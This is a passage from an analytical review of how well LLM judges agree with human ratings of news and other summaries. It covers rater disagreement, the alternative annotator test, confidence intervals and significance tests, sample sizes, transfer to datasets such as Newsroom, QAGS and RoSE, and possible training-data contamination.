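The leave-one-out figures also suggest that the ceilings are slightly too low. An expert who correlates at 0.722 with the average of two others would correlate at about 0.66 with either of them alone, which is higher than the 0.559 used to calculate the ceiling for coherence. The 0.559 is probably lower because its calculation treats constant differences in strictness between experts as noise, although these differences do not lower a correlation with the panel's average. Using 0.66 would raise the ceiling to 0.92 and lower the corrected figure from 0.64 to about 0.61.

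### Summaries that the experts disagreed about

An overall figure mixes summaries on which the experts were unanimous with summaries on which they were not. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, separated the two. They used G-Eval's published GPT-4 ratings and collected new ones from Mistral Large 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, with 20 answers per summary. Then they compared the judge's median score with the median of the three experts. These are the results for Mistral, which had the highest overall alpha of the three:

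| Aspect | Experts' scores | Share of summaries | Alpha among experts | Alpha, Mistral and experts | Rho, Mistral and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | All summaries | 100% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Coherence | All three the same | 12% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Coherence | All three different | 21% | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | All summaries | 100% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Relevance | All three the same | 14% | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
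| Relevance | All three different | 19% | -0.09 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Over all summaries, Mistral's alpha is only a little below the experts' own, so Mistral looks nearly as good as another expert. Elangovan and colleagues call this an illusion caused by the uncertain cases. Mistral appears to do better than the experts when they disagree with each other, but it is far behind them when they are unanimous.

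In one simulation, two people label each item and a random number generator adds a third label. On items where the two people disagree, the random label can't agree with them less than they agree with each other, since it matches either one of them or neither. With enough such items, random labels can seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The random labels do visibly worse only on items where both people gave the same answer.

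The warning is sound, but the result in the table comes partly from how the comparison was set up. The experts' alpha is 1.00 in the unanimous group because the researchers chose that group for its unanimity, so no judge could have matched it. The overall comparison, however, favours the judge because it uses the median of three experts as the target instead of one expert's rating. Against a single randomly chosen expert, Mistral's alpha on coherence drops from 0.49 to about 0.42, compared with 0.55 among the experts.

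It is more useful to compare the judge's own results across groups, where alpha and rho diverge. On coherence, Mistral's alpha is lower for the unanimous summaries than for the disputed ones, but its rho is slightly higher. The experts were most often unanimous about very good and very bad summaries. Mistral never gave a 1 for coherence and hardly ever a 5, although 24% of the summaries had an expert median of 5. It could therefore put the unanimous cases in roughly the right order while giving them scores far from the experts'. Having more very good and very bad summaries also widens the range of quality in the unanimous group, which tends to raise rho, so the increase on relevance from 0.42 to 0.71 does not all come from clearer human ratings.

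The choice of expert matters most on the disputed summaries. On relevance, Mistral has the highest rho of the three judges when they are compared with the experts' median rating. When they are compared with one randomly chosen expert instead, Claude has the highest, at 0.22. In the paper's appendix, which apparently uses another random draw, GPT-4 has the highest, at 0.31. In a dataset with only one rater per summary, the ranking of judges could therefore depend on which rater happened to score each summary.

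Even the median of three experts' scores can be a misleading standard for a judge. In an example from Elangovan and colleagues, experts score three summaries 2-2-3, 1-2-2 and 2-3-3, so the medians are 2, 2 and 3. One judge gives the summaries 3, 1 and 2, each matching a score from at least one expert for that summary. Another gives them 1, 3 and 4, which match no expert's score for the same summary. Yet the second judge correlates better with the medians, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82 compared with 0 for the first. Elangovan and colleagues suggest reporting results separately for different levels of rater agreement and adding a measure that compares the whole distribution of human scores with the judge's.

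### The alternative annotator test

None of these coefficients has a set threshold at which a judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the judge or the omitted rater agrees more closely with the others.

Suppose three experts score a summary 2, 4 and 4, and the judge gives it a 4. When the first expert is left out, the judge matches the other two exactly and the first expert misses by two points, so the judge wins. When either of the others is left out, that expert and the judge have the same score, so the tie counts for both. Repeating this for every summary gives, for each expert, the share of summaries on which the judge was at least as close to the other two experts, and the share on which the expert was.

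The judge beats an expert if its share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers. If an expert was at least as close as the judge on 80% of the summaries, the judge must be at least as close as the expert on significantly more than 60%. The judge passes if it beats at least half the raters, which on SummEval means two of the three experts. Because of the allowance, a judge that passes can still be worse than the person it replaces.

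None of the six models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed the test on SummEval with a plain prompt, and none beat even one expert. When the researchers tested each aspect separately, most of the models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. This fits Narayanan's baselines, which are highest for consistency and fluency.

Adding four scored examples to the prompt changed the outcome. In repeated tests on 100 ratings at a time, GPT-4o-mini beat 77% of the experts on average and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 59%, so both passed. The examples probably helped mainly by showing the models how generously the experts scored. The test rewards scores close to the experts', so a judge that ranks the summaries perfectly can still fail by scoring too strictly. Calderon and colleagues describe a version that uses ranks for researchers who care only about order.

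When ratings are skewed, a judge can score well by mostly giving the most common rating, as the small model Mistral-7B shows. It was at least as close as the experts on 62% of all the ratings, the best share of any model with a plain prompt, yet its Pearson correlation with them was only 0.12, the worst. The high share came from consistency, where the experts gave a 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral-7B also gave mostly 5s and passed on that aspect, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time.

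A program that gave every summary a 5 would also pass on consistency. It would tie with an expert whenever the expert gave a 5. Even if it lost every other case, the expert's share would be about 0.11 higher than its own, well within the allowance of 0.2. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rarer scores more weight when ratings are this uneven.

They also warn that a researcher could make a judge pass by comparing it with careless raters, so they ask researchers to report how well the raters agree with one another alongside the result. This safeguard would not be enough for SummEval, because its crowdworkers agree with one another reasonably well.

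The test needs several people who have rated the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It takes a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether the mixed ratings agree significantly less than the all-human ratings. Judges passed in about half of the real-world set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

### Which summaries are hard to judge

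A judge could match people's average scores and still go wrong on different summaries from the ones that people find difficult. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, looked for this with a method from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model. It explains each rating by the quality of the summary, the strictness of the rater and the severity of the aspect:

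log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = quality − strictness − severity − thresholdᶜ

P(c) is the probability of a rating of c, and the threshold measures how hard it is to move from c to the next score up. A better summary or a more lenient rater makes the higher score more likely. Cong's team fitted the model once to the human ratings and once to the ratings of 17 open LLMs with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, which gave them two estimates of every summary's quality.

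With all eight human raters, the two estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.371. Keeping only the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters raised it to 0.408. Also dropping the crowdworkers raised it to 0.688. Changing the human panel made a much larger difference than changing the judges, as in Narayanan's results.

The 0.688 correlation compares ratings pooled across all four aspects and several raters, with 12 ratings per summary from the experts and 28 from the judges. Pooling averages out much of the noise, so the 0.688 is not evidence that these judges are better than GPT-4 was at 0.514.

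Cong and colleagues measured how difficult a summary was to rate on one aspect by the average gap between its actual ratings and those the fitted model predicted. They call a large gap residual hardness. Across the 6,400 combinations of summary and aspect, hardness for people and hardness for judges were barely correlated (rho = 0.089). The correlation was about the same between the stronger judges and the experts (rho = 0.092).

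The mismatch was largest on consistency. With each group's overall median as the cutoff, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for the judges and 51% were hard for people. Coherence was harder for people (57%) than for the judges (35%). Cong and colleagues suggest that checking facts against the article is difficult for the models, while people apply more varied standards to coherence.

That is plausible, but "hard" has a narrow meaning here. The model gives each summary a single quality value for all four aspects, so if a well-written summary contains a false claim, an accurate low score for consistency counts as a large deviation. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may reflect poor model fit or disagreement between raters, and may not mean the same thing for people and machines.

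They also tried to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for LLM judges, using features such as length, wording and the number of digits. Given one such case and one other, their classifier picked the right one 63% of the time, and 72% on relevance, where guessing would give 50%. That might help an editor decide which summaries to check first, but the classifier would miss too many of these cases for the editor to skip the rest.

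## How much uncertainty small samples leave

The correlation between a judge and human raters is estimated from a limited set of texts, and a different set would give a different number. Most papers on LLM judges report the correlation to three decimals but don't report how much it might vary. On SummEval, the amount of variation depends on whether the new set would contain new articles, new summarization systems or both.

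### Why 1,600 summaries are not 1,600 observations

If SummEval's 1,600 summaries were independent of one another, a dataset-level correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.54. (If researchers drew many samples and computed such an interval from each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.) But the summaries come from only 100 articles and 16 systems. Their scores aren't independent, because summaries by the same system tend to have similar strengths and flaws, and some articles are harder to summarize than others. In the extreme case where neither the human score nor the judge score varied among a system's 100 summaries, the dataset would contain only 16 observations, each repeated 100 times.

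Survey statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size. For n observations in groups of m,

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

where the ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Pearson's r is the average product of two standardised scores, so the variance that matters here is roughly that of the products. If only 3% of it lay between the 16 systems, the 1,600 summaries would be worth about 400 independent ones.

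When the judge is applied to new articles summarised by the same 16 systems, the only uncertainty comes from which articles were sampled. This uncertainty is modest for a summary-level correlation. With 16 summaries per article and a true rho of 0.5, the coefficient for a single article varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Averaging over 100 articles divides that by 10, which gives an interval of about 0.04 either side of the mean, or a little more if some articles are truly harder to judge than others.

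A developer with a new system also needs to know how much the correlation varies between sets of systems, and 16 systems is a much smaller sample than 100 articles. The small sample is most obvious at the system level, where each system contributes only one pair of averages to the correlation.

### Fisher's transformation

The standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation is Fisher's transformation. The possible values of r stop at 1, so a high estimate has more room to be wrong downwards than upwards. Fisher's formula stretches the scale to remove this asymmetry:

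z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

On Fisher's z scale, the estimate has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the sample size. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting the two results back into correlations, gives a 95% confidence interval.

Gao and colleagues found a system-level rho of 0.833 for ChatGPT on consistency, across 16 systems. The Fisher transformation gives a z of 1.198, with a standard error of 1/√13, or 0.277. The 95% limits are 0.654 and 1.742, which convert back to correlations of 0.57 and 0.94. ROUGE-1's correlation of 0.744 on the same aspect is well inside that range.

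The calculation is only approximate for Spearman's rho. A common correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + r²/2), which widens the interval to 0.51–0.95. The formula also assumes that the scores are normally distributed. It accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of systems, so it misses the effect of the prompt. With two other prompts, the same ChatGPT correlation was close to zero or negative, far outside either interval.

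Shen's analysis also has a small sample of only 12 systems. Its meta-correlation of -0.53 for GPT-4 on coherence has an interval of about -0.85 to 0.06, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 agrees less with the experts on better systems.

With so few points, a single system can also change the correlation considerably. *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* (Graham and Baldwin, 2014) compares two metrics for Spanish–English machine translation. Both had a rho of 0.965 with human scores, but Pearson's r was 0.881 for one and 0.971 for the other. Most of that gap came from the system that people rated worst.

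### Resampling articles and systems

Bootstrapping does not assume normality. It treats the dataset as a stand-in for the population, draws many new datasets from it at random, and measures how much the correlation varies between them. Items are drawn with replacement, so some appear more than once in a new dataset and others not at all.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth adapted this method to summarisation in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*. They compared three ways of resampling a set of scores in which every system is scored on every article: resampling only the articles, only the systems, or both. The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the resulting correlations.

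To test the intervals, they randomly split the systems and articles into two halves, calculated an interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. They repeated this 1,000 times with QAEval, a metric based on answering questions about the text. The table shows how often the interval contained the other half's correlation on SummEval.

| Method | System level | Summary level |
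|---|---|---|
| Fisher's transformation | 87% | 100% |
| Resampling articles only | 70% | 73% |
| Resampling systems only | 81% | 73% |
| Resampling both | 98% | 93% |

Deutsch, Dror and Roth take 95% as the target for how often an interval from one half of the data should contain the correlation in the other half, and conclude that researchers should resample both articles and systems. That target is too high, because the correlation in the second half is also a noisy estimate. If both halves are equally noisy, a perfect 95% interval for the true correlation would contain the second half's estimate only about 83% of the time. Against the 83% target, resampling articles alone still gives intervals that are too narrow, but resampling both gives intervals that are somewhat too wide. At the system level, Fisher's transformation does quite well.

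Their published intervals, which use Kendall's tau and resample both, are very wide. The interval for ROUGE-2's system-level correlation with the experts' relevance ratings on SummEval runs from -0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 might put anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. The researchers consider the extremes unlikely, and the true range is probably narrower for the reason just given. Fisher's method gives an interval of about 0.11 to 0.70 for a tau of 0.45 over 16 systems, which is still too wide to tell a useful metric from a poor one.

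ROUGE-2's interval was narrower, at 0.49 to 0.74, on the ratings from a 2008 summarisation contest, which had 58 systems but only 48 inputs, compared with SummEval's 100 articles. Having more systems should roughly halve the width, which explains only part of the difference from SummEval.

Wide intervals can overlap even when one metric is clearly better, because an easy set of summaries raises both correlations. So the researchers also tested the differences directly, with a permutation test. They put two metrics' scores on the same scale, swapped them at random for about half the summaries, and recalculated the difference between the two correlations. If few random swaps produce a difference as large as the real one, the real difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

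The comparison covered 13 metrics, counting four versions of ROUGE. At the system level on SummEval and the 2008 contest, only QAEval and BERTScore stood out as significantly better than others, and the test found no significant difference between those two. At the summary level, BERTScore beat all the other metrics. No other metric consistently outperformed every version of ROUGE, although several were designed to improve on it.

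Even this may overstate how many system-level differences are real. The test swaps the two metrics' scores summary by summary, which mixes their tendencies to favor particular systems. After averaging over 100 articles, the shuffled metrics look almost identical, so a difference that exists only because of which 16 systems were chosen can seem significant. The researchers measured how often the test detected a true difference, but not how often it found a false one.

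### Comparing two judges on the same summaries

The Williams test is a quicker way to check whether one judge correlates better than another with the same human scores. Fisher's transformation can compare correlations from separate samples, but two judges tested on SummEval share the same summaries and human ratings, so their correlations share some error. Graham and Baldwin recommend the Williams test because it accounts for this.

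Let r₁ and r₂ be the two judges' correlations with people, and r₁₂ the correlation between the judges' own scores. The test statistic is

t = (r₁ − r₂)√[(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³]

with K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁² − r₂² + 2r₁₂r₁r₂. One compares t with a t distribution that has n − 3 degrees of freedom.

For ChatGPT's 0.833 and ROUGE-1's 0.744 over 16 systems, t is 0.80 if the two sets of scores correlate at 0.7, and 1.9 if they correlate at 0.95. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires about 1.77. The same lead of 0.089 can therefore be significant or not, depending on how similar the judges are. If they nearly always agree, their few disagreements are more informative. (The test is designed for Pearson's r, so these results are approximate.)

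Graham and Baldwin applied the test to metrics from a 2012 machine translation competition covering seven language pairs. The standard metric was BLEU, which counts shared word sequences much as ROUGE does. Only 34% of the competing metrics were significantly better than BLEU on a given language pair, and no metric was significantly better on all seven.

The test is weaker when correlations are lower, as they usually are in summarisation. In a German–English translation competition with correlations averaging 0.9, it found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics. When Deutsch, Dror and Roth shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, only three remained significant. In their simulations on SummEval, the test almost never detected that ROUGE-1 was better than a version altered to ignore some of the summary's words.

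Chiang and Lee compared ChatGPT prompts on all 1,600 summaries using the Williams test, which treats the summaries as independent. One significant difference was a drop of 0.042 in the correlation with human ratings of fluency when they added evaluation steps. If the ratings from the two prompts correlated at 0.7, t would be 2.3 with 1,600 independent summaries but only 1.2 with an effective sample of 400. The evidence is stronger for the much larger gain on coherence from having ChatGPT analyse the summary before rating it, where t would be about 3 even with an effective sample of 100.

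Liu and colleagues report neither a confidence interval nor a significance test for G-Eval's lead of 0.04 over UniEval, and Chiang and Lee left the GPT-4 results out of their own tests. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is the source of UniEval's 0.474. The G-Eval paper prints the same figures to the third decimal, so Liu's team probably copied them rather than running UniEval again. A proper comparison would need both methods' scores for every summary.

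A rough calculation suggests that the lead is probably real for these 16 systems. The lead on one aspect can be estimated by subtracting UniEval's rho from GPT-4's on each article and averaging the 100 differences. If each rho has a standard deviation of 0.22 between articles and the two have a correlation of 0.5, that average has a standard error of 0.022, so a lead of 0.04 is 1.8 standard errors. Averaging over four aspects reduces the standard error by up to half, and the corrected fluency figures raise the lead to about 0.06.

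G-Eval's lead is less certain for other systems, and resampling would also miss how much UniEval's result depends on how it was trained. Zhong and colleagues got a mean rho of 0.474 when they trained UniEval on one aspect after another, and 0.443 when they trained it on all four at once. That difference of 0.031 is about three quarters of G-Eval's reported lead.

### Two small validation studies

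Some of the highest correlations for LLM judges come from studies with very few systems. In *CourtPressGER* (Nagl, Elganayni and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded press releases that models had written about German court decisions. Its scores correlated with human rankings at rho = -0.939. This is strong agreement; the sign is negative because people gave rank 1 to the best release.

The correlation is based on 10 model configurations, and Fisher's transformation gives an interval of 0.76 to 0.99 for its magnitude. But the configurations use only six underlying models. Four of these appear twice, either with different ways of handling long documents or before and after extra training. With six independent observations, the interval would start at 0.54.

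The human sample is also small. Three annotators, one of them a licensed attorney, ranked releases for 14 cases. Every published average rank is a whole number divided by 14, so each case apparently contributed one ranking rather than three. The top three configurations had rank totals of 38, 41 and 42, and one different judgement could reorder them. The published averages give a rho of 0.952 in magnitude rather than the reported 0.939, a difference that swapping one neighbouring pair would produce.

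Nagl and colleagues acknowledge that their human sample is too small for statistically significant conclusions, yet they report p < 0.001 for the correlation. The p-value is believable, since chance would rarely produce such similar orderings. It supports the modest claim that Claude can separate GPT-4o from much weaker models. The configurations' average human ranks ran from 2.7 to 10.4, so most pairs were easy to order.

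Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim from less data in *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization*. Master's students, GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B rated five systems' summaries of 30 patents. The researchers report correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 on accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and conclude that language models can evaluate summaries as effectively as people.

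The study used 150 summaries, but the correlations compare only five pairs of averages, one for each system. On accuracy and overall quality, GPT-4 ranks the systems in the same order as the students except for one swap between neighbors, which gives a rho of 0.9. Its 95% confidence interval by Fisher's method is 0.09 to 0.99. With the correction for Spearman's rho, the interval extends below zero.

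The significance marks are also doubtful. Five systems can be ordered in 120 ways, and 10 of those give a rho of at least 0.9 or at most -0.9. The two-sided p-value for a rho of 0.9 is 10/120, or 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper marks some correlations of 0.9 as significant at the 5% level and others at the 0.1% level, but with five untied ranks they should all have the same p-value. In the appendix, each rho has the same marks as Pearson's r for the same pair of ratings, so the marks probably belong to r.

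Nguyen and colleagues report that GPT-4's correlation on clarity, 0.821, was not significant. Five systems are too few to distinguish 0.821 from 0.9, so this result is not evidence that GPT-4 judges clarity worse than accuracy. The printed averages, however, give a rho of only 0.70, and 0.821 appears only if one of GPT-4's averages, printed as 3.32, should be 3.2. A change of 0.12 points in one average therefore moves the correlation by 0.12.

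One outlying system also strongly influences the correlation. The students gave GPT-3.5's summaries an average of 4.45 for overall quality, while the other four systems averaged between 1.7 and 2.6. Without GPT-3.5, Pearson's r between GPT-4 and the students falls from 0.942 to 0.76, based on only four systems.

### How large a sample would be enough

Suppose two judges have true correlations of 0.45 and 0.55 with human ratings, a larger gap than most between competing methods on SummEval. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting this gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

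If each judge rates a different set of summaries, the study needs about 880 independent summaries per judge. The two correlations are 0.134 apart on Fisher's scale, so each set needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.134² + 3 summaries, where 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. A study using Spearman's rho would need about 12% more summaries.

Having both judges rate the same summaries is much more efficient. The Williams formula then gives these approximate numbers:

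| Correlation between the judges' scores | Independent summaries needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 530 |
| 0.7 | 330 |
| 0.9 | 110 |

At the system level, the same numbers apply to systems, so a study would need between 110 and 530 of them. SummEval has 16. With a sample of that size, researchers can show that a judge ranks systems far better than chance, but they can't expect to tell two moderately good judges apart.

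Summary-level comparisons are more feasible if the conclusion only has to hold for the same 16 systems. Under the assumptions used for G-Eval and UniEval, about 40 articles would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.45 from one of 0.55 on one aspect. A gap of 0.04 would take about 240 articles, and a gap of 0.02 about 950.

Adding articles does little to reduce the uncertainty about new systems. Fisher's interval for a system-level correlation depends on the number of systems, so the same correlation would have an equally wide interval with 10,000 articles.

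## Whether the agreement carries over to other datasets

Results on other datasets can show whether a judge also works with other systems, raters and kinds of text, but datasets differ in several ways at once. The biggest difference is often the question the raters had to answer, so a lower correlation doesn't always mean the judge is worse.

### A second news dataset

Gao and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on Newsroom, another set of news summaries with human ratings. They used the same prompt but replaced consistency with informativeness, to match what Newsroom's raters had scored. ChatGPT's summary-level rho was 0.484 for coherence, 0.480 for fluency, 0.521 for informativeness and 0.524 for relevance. The table compares the mean rho over four aspects on the two datasets.

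| Judge or metric | SummEval | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
| BARTScore | 0.282 | 0.650 |
| BARTScore, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 0.380 | 0.619 |
| ChatGPT | 0.462 | 0.502 |

ChatGPT's agreement with human raters carried over from SummEval to Newsroom, but its lead over older metrics did not. On Newsroom, its correlation with human ratings was about 0.15 lower than BARTScore's.

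Extra training on CNN/DailyMail raised BARTScore's correlation by 0.10 on SummEval, whose articles all come from that collection, and lowered it slightly on Newsroom. BARTScore gives copied sentences a high score because they are very probable given the article. This may explain why it did so well on Newsroom, though that is only a guess. If the copied summaries there were also the better ones, BARTScore would have ranked them correctly without assessing much else.

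This is among the fairest comparisons with SummEval, because the model, the prompt and the level at which correlation is computed are the same. The main weakness is the small number of systems. The published system-level values are consistent only with seven systems, so each article's coefficient depends on the order of just seven summaries.

### Checking facts sentence by sentence

QAGS tests factual consistency only. It has 235 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles by the Bottom-Up system and 239 summaries from XSum, a news dataset with very short summaries, by BART. Three Mechanical Turk workers marked each sentence as consistent with the article or not, and the average of their marks is the summary's score. Liu and colleagues report these correlations for G-Eval and older metrics:

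| Judge or metric | CNN/DailyMail, rho | XSum, rho | Mean rho | Mean r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.418 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.278 |
| BARTScore | 0.680 | 0.159 | 0.420 | 0.459 |
| UniEval | 0.662 | 0.488 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.516 | 0.406 | 0.461 | 0.344 |
| GPT-4 | 0.685 | 0.537 | 0.611 | 0.599 |

GPT-4's advantage is almost entirely on XSum, where the summaries copy less of the article's wording. On the CNN/DailyMail half, its rho is only 0.005 higher than BARTScore's, and its Pearson's r is 0.104 lower. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used ChatGPT to judge whether single sentences were supported. Its answers matched the workers' on 84.9% of the CNN/DailyMail sentences and 75.7% of the XSum ones. DAE, an older fact-checking classifier, matched them on 84.6% and 63.6%.

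GPT-4's mean of 0.611 on QAGS is higher than its 0.507 for consistency on SummEval, but the two figures measure different things. Each QAGS article has only one summary, so the coefficient compares summaries of different articles. Each half of QAGS also contains only one system's output, so the judge can't raise its correlation by telling good systems from bad ones. This makes 0.611 rather impressive, although a yes-or-no question about each sentence is probably easier to agree on than a rating from 1 to 5.

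GPT-4 agreed fairly well with the QAGS raters, who were also crowdworkers. The near-zero agreement with SummEval's crowdworkers is therefore not typical of crowd ratings.

Small open models have since performed about as well as GPT-4 on QAGS. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters in *LLM-ReSum*. The judges' Kendall's tau ranged from 0.46 to 0.61 on XSum and from 0.51 to 0.63 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 0.472 and 0.591 for GPT-4 in the G-Eval paper. These judges gave whole-number scores, so ties may have raised their tau somewhat.

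Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues overstate the judges' lead on the CNN/DailyMail half. They put the best older metric at 0.48, but their own results include a version of BARTScore at 0.57. Against that version, their best combination of judges leads by 0.08 instead of 0.17.

### Counting the facts a summary recovers

The lowest figures on news come from RoSE, a dataset that Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. They wanted human ratings that were less subjective than scores from 1 to 5. They first split each human-written reference summary into atomic content units (ACUs), short statements that each contain a single fact. Crowdworkers who had passed a test then checked which of these facts appeared in each system's summary. The score is a simple share:

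ACU score = facts found in the summary / facts in the reference

If a reference contains ten facts and the summary includes four of them, its score is 0.4. Longer summaries have room for more facts, so a second version multiplies the score by a penalty:

normalised score = ACU score × exp[min(0, (1 − s/r)/α)]

Here s and r are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words, and α controls the strength of the penalty. A summary no longer than the reference is not penalised. The researchers chose α so that the normalised score would not correlate with length.

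The test data cover 500 documents each from CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues. Twelve systems summarised the CNN/DailyMail articles and eight summarised the others. Three workers checked each summary, and their agreement (alpha) was about 0.76, compared with 0.49 for SummEval's crowdworkers.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues ran G-Eval on these summaries. The table shows summary-level tau, with the means from the G-Eval preprint for SummEval:

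| Judge or metric | SummEval | RoSE, CNN/DailyMail | RoSE, XSum | RoSE, SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.150 | 0.468 | 0.293 | 0.439 |
| GPT-4 (G-Eval) | 0.418 | 0.274 | 0.185 | 0.405 |

On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's tau falls by about a third, while ROUGE-1's triples. ROUGE-1 ranked the same summaries well, so a narrow range of quality can't be the main reason for GPT-4's low figure, even though RoSE contains only fairly recent systems.

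A better explanation is that the ACU score measures how far a summary includes the same facts as one human writer's summary. ROUGE compares summaries with that same text, but someone who had only the article would have to guess which facts the writer chose.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also had workers rate summaries by the 12 CNN/DailyMail systems from 1 to 5, once against the article and once against the reference. Across the systems, the normalised ACU score had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the reference-based ratings but -0.09 with the article-based ratings. A judge that reproduced the article-based ratings perfectly would therefore have looked useless when compared with the ACU scores on RoSE. With only 12 systems, the interval around -0.09 is wide, from about -0.63 to 0.51, but even its upper end is only a moderate correlation. ROUGE-1 lost its advantage when it was compared with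 the article-based ratings, where its system-level tau was -0.21, down from 0.64 with the normalised ACU score.

In a comparison of GPT-3 with three other systems, workers who saw the article gave GPT-3's summaries the highest average score, 3.76, and the human-written references the lowest, 2.94. But GPT-3 had the lowest ACU score, 0.268, so a judge that agreed with these workers and ranked GPT-3 first would have been wrong by RoSE's standard.

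The article-based ratings are not a good standard either. The workers agreed poorly with one another (alpha was 0.22), and across systems their ratings correlated at 0.88 with summary length. Their ratings also correlated at 0.93 with those from workers who had not seen the article, so the workers may have rewarded long, pleasant summaries more than accurate coverage.

Stureborg and colleagues used RoSE to check the settings they had chosen on SummEval. Scoring from 1 to 10, GPT-4-Turbo reached a tau of 0.220 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.308 on SAMSum, compared with GPT-4's 0.428 on SummEval with the same scale. Their paper describes the ACUs as facts from the article, but RoSE takes them from the reference summary, which their prompt doesn't include. The judge therefore had to predict which facts the reference writer had chosen, which probably accounts for much of the drop. The higher figure on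 SAMSum fits this explanation, since its short dialogues leave a writer less choice about what to include.

Their method was significantly better than their own version of G-Eval on both sets, so some of the improvement from SummEval carried over. But both of their figures are lower than the 0.274 and 0.405 that Liu, Fabbri and colleagues got from G-Eval with an earlier GPT-4. The two teams' results on the same dataset differ by 0.05 to 0.10, perhaps because of the model, the prompt or the averaging.

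A judge given the list of facts does not have to guess what to look for, but this did not help ChatGPT much in 2023. Gao and colleagues showed it summaries from REALSumm, an older dataset built similarly to RoSE, along with the facts to look for. ChatGPT agreed with the human annotators on only 64.4% of the facts, barely more than DAE's 63.0%. The mismatch in targets therefore probably does not fully explain the low scores, at least for weaker models.

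### Whether the judges have seen the ratings

SummEval's ratings have been public since 2020, and developers train language models on text from the web. The experts' scores could therefore have been in a judge's training data, in which case its agreement with them would partly reflect memorization. Researchers call this contamination. Stureborg and colleagues give it as one reason for testing on RoSE, which they considered unlikely to be in the training data. But RoSE could have been included too, because it was released in December 2022, about a year before GPT-4-Turbo.

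The lower results on RoSE are not evidence of contamination, because the target changed along with the dataset. A direct test would have people rate new summaries by the same systems, with the same instructions, after the model's training had ended. If the judge agreed clearly better with the old ratings than with the new ones, memorization would be a likely reason. Another test would show the model part of the published data and check whether it can continue with the correct scores.

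Some published results give indirect evidence, mostly against the idea that the judges simply recall the ratings. SummEval's public files contain the crowdworkers' ratings as well as the experts', yet Narayanan's six Qwen2.5 judges hardly agreed with the crowdworkers. On fluency, a judge that had memorized the experts' ratings would mostly give 5s, but Gemma-3 usually gave lower scores. These findings concern particular open models, and they do not rule out a less direct benefit, such as from training on papers that discuss the dataset's best and worst systems.

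Recent datasets give better evidence, because people rated the summaries after the judges had finished training. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, five current models agreed well with newly collected human rankings. Judges from 2024 also reached correlations above 0.5 on most measures in a 2025 benchmark, described in the section on other genres. These judges couldn't have memorized the ratings, so a judge can agree moderately well with people without doing so. We still don't know whether memorization raised any of the SummEval figures.

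A judge may also have seen the articles and their human-written highlights, which are older and more widely copied than the ratings. Knowing the highlights could help it predict which content the experts considered relevant. *References Matter* raises the same concern about datasets like SummEval. It reports no signs of memorisation but says that a proper answer would need controlled experiments.

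### Long documents

*LLM-ReSum* is also the main source for the claim that LLM judges fail on long documents. It uses 17 scientific papers from arXiv and 17 government reports, each summarised by 12 systems. Three experts had marked every sentence of the summaries for factual consistency and relevance. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the accuracy score had a tau of -0.35 on the arXiv papers and 0.22 on the government reports.

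Those two figures are much weaker evidence than they seem. The printed values are consistent with correlations between the averages of 12 systems, not between single summaries. With 12 systems, a judge with no skill would get a tau between about -0.43 and 0.43 in 95% of cases, and both figures lie within that range. They should be compared with the same judge's system-level tau on SummEval, which was 0.57. The gap between 0.57 and -0.35 is hard to explain by chance alone, so this set-up probably did worse on the scientific papers.

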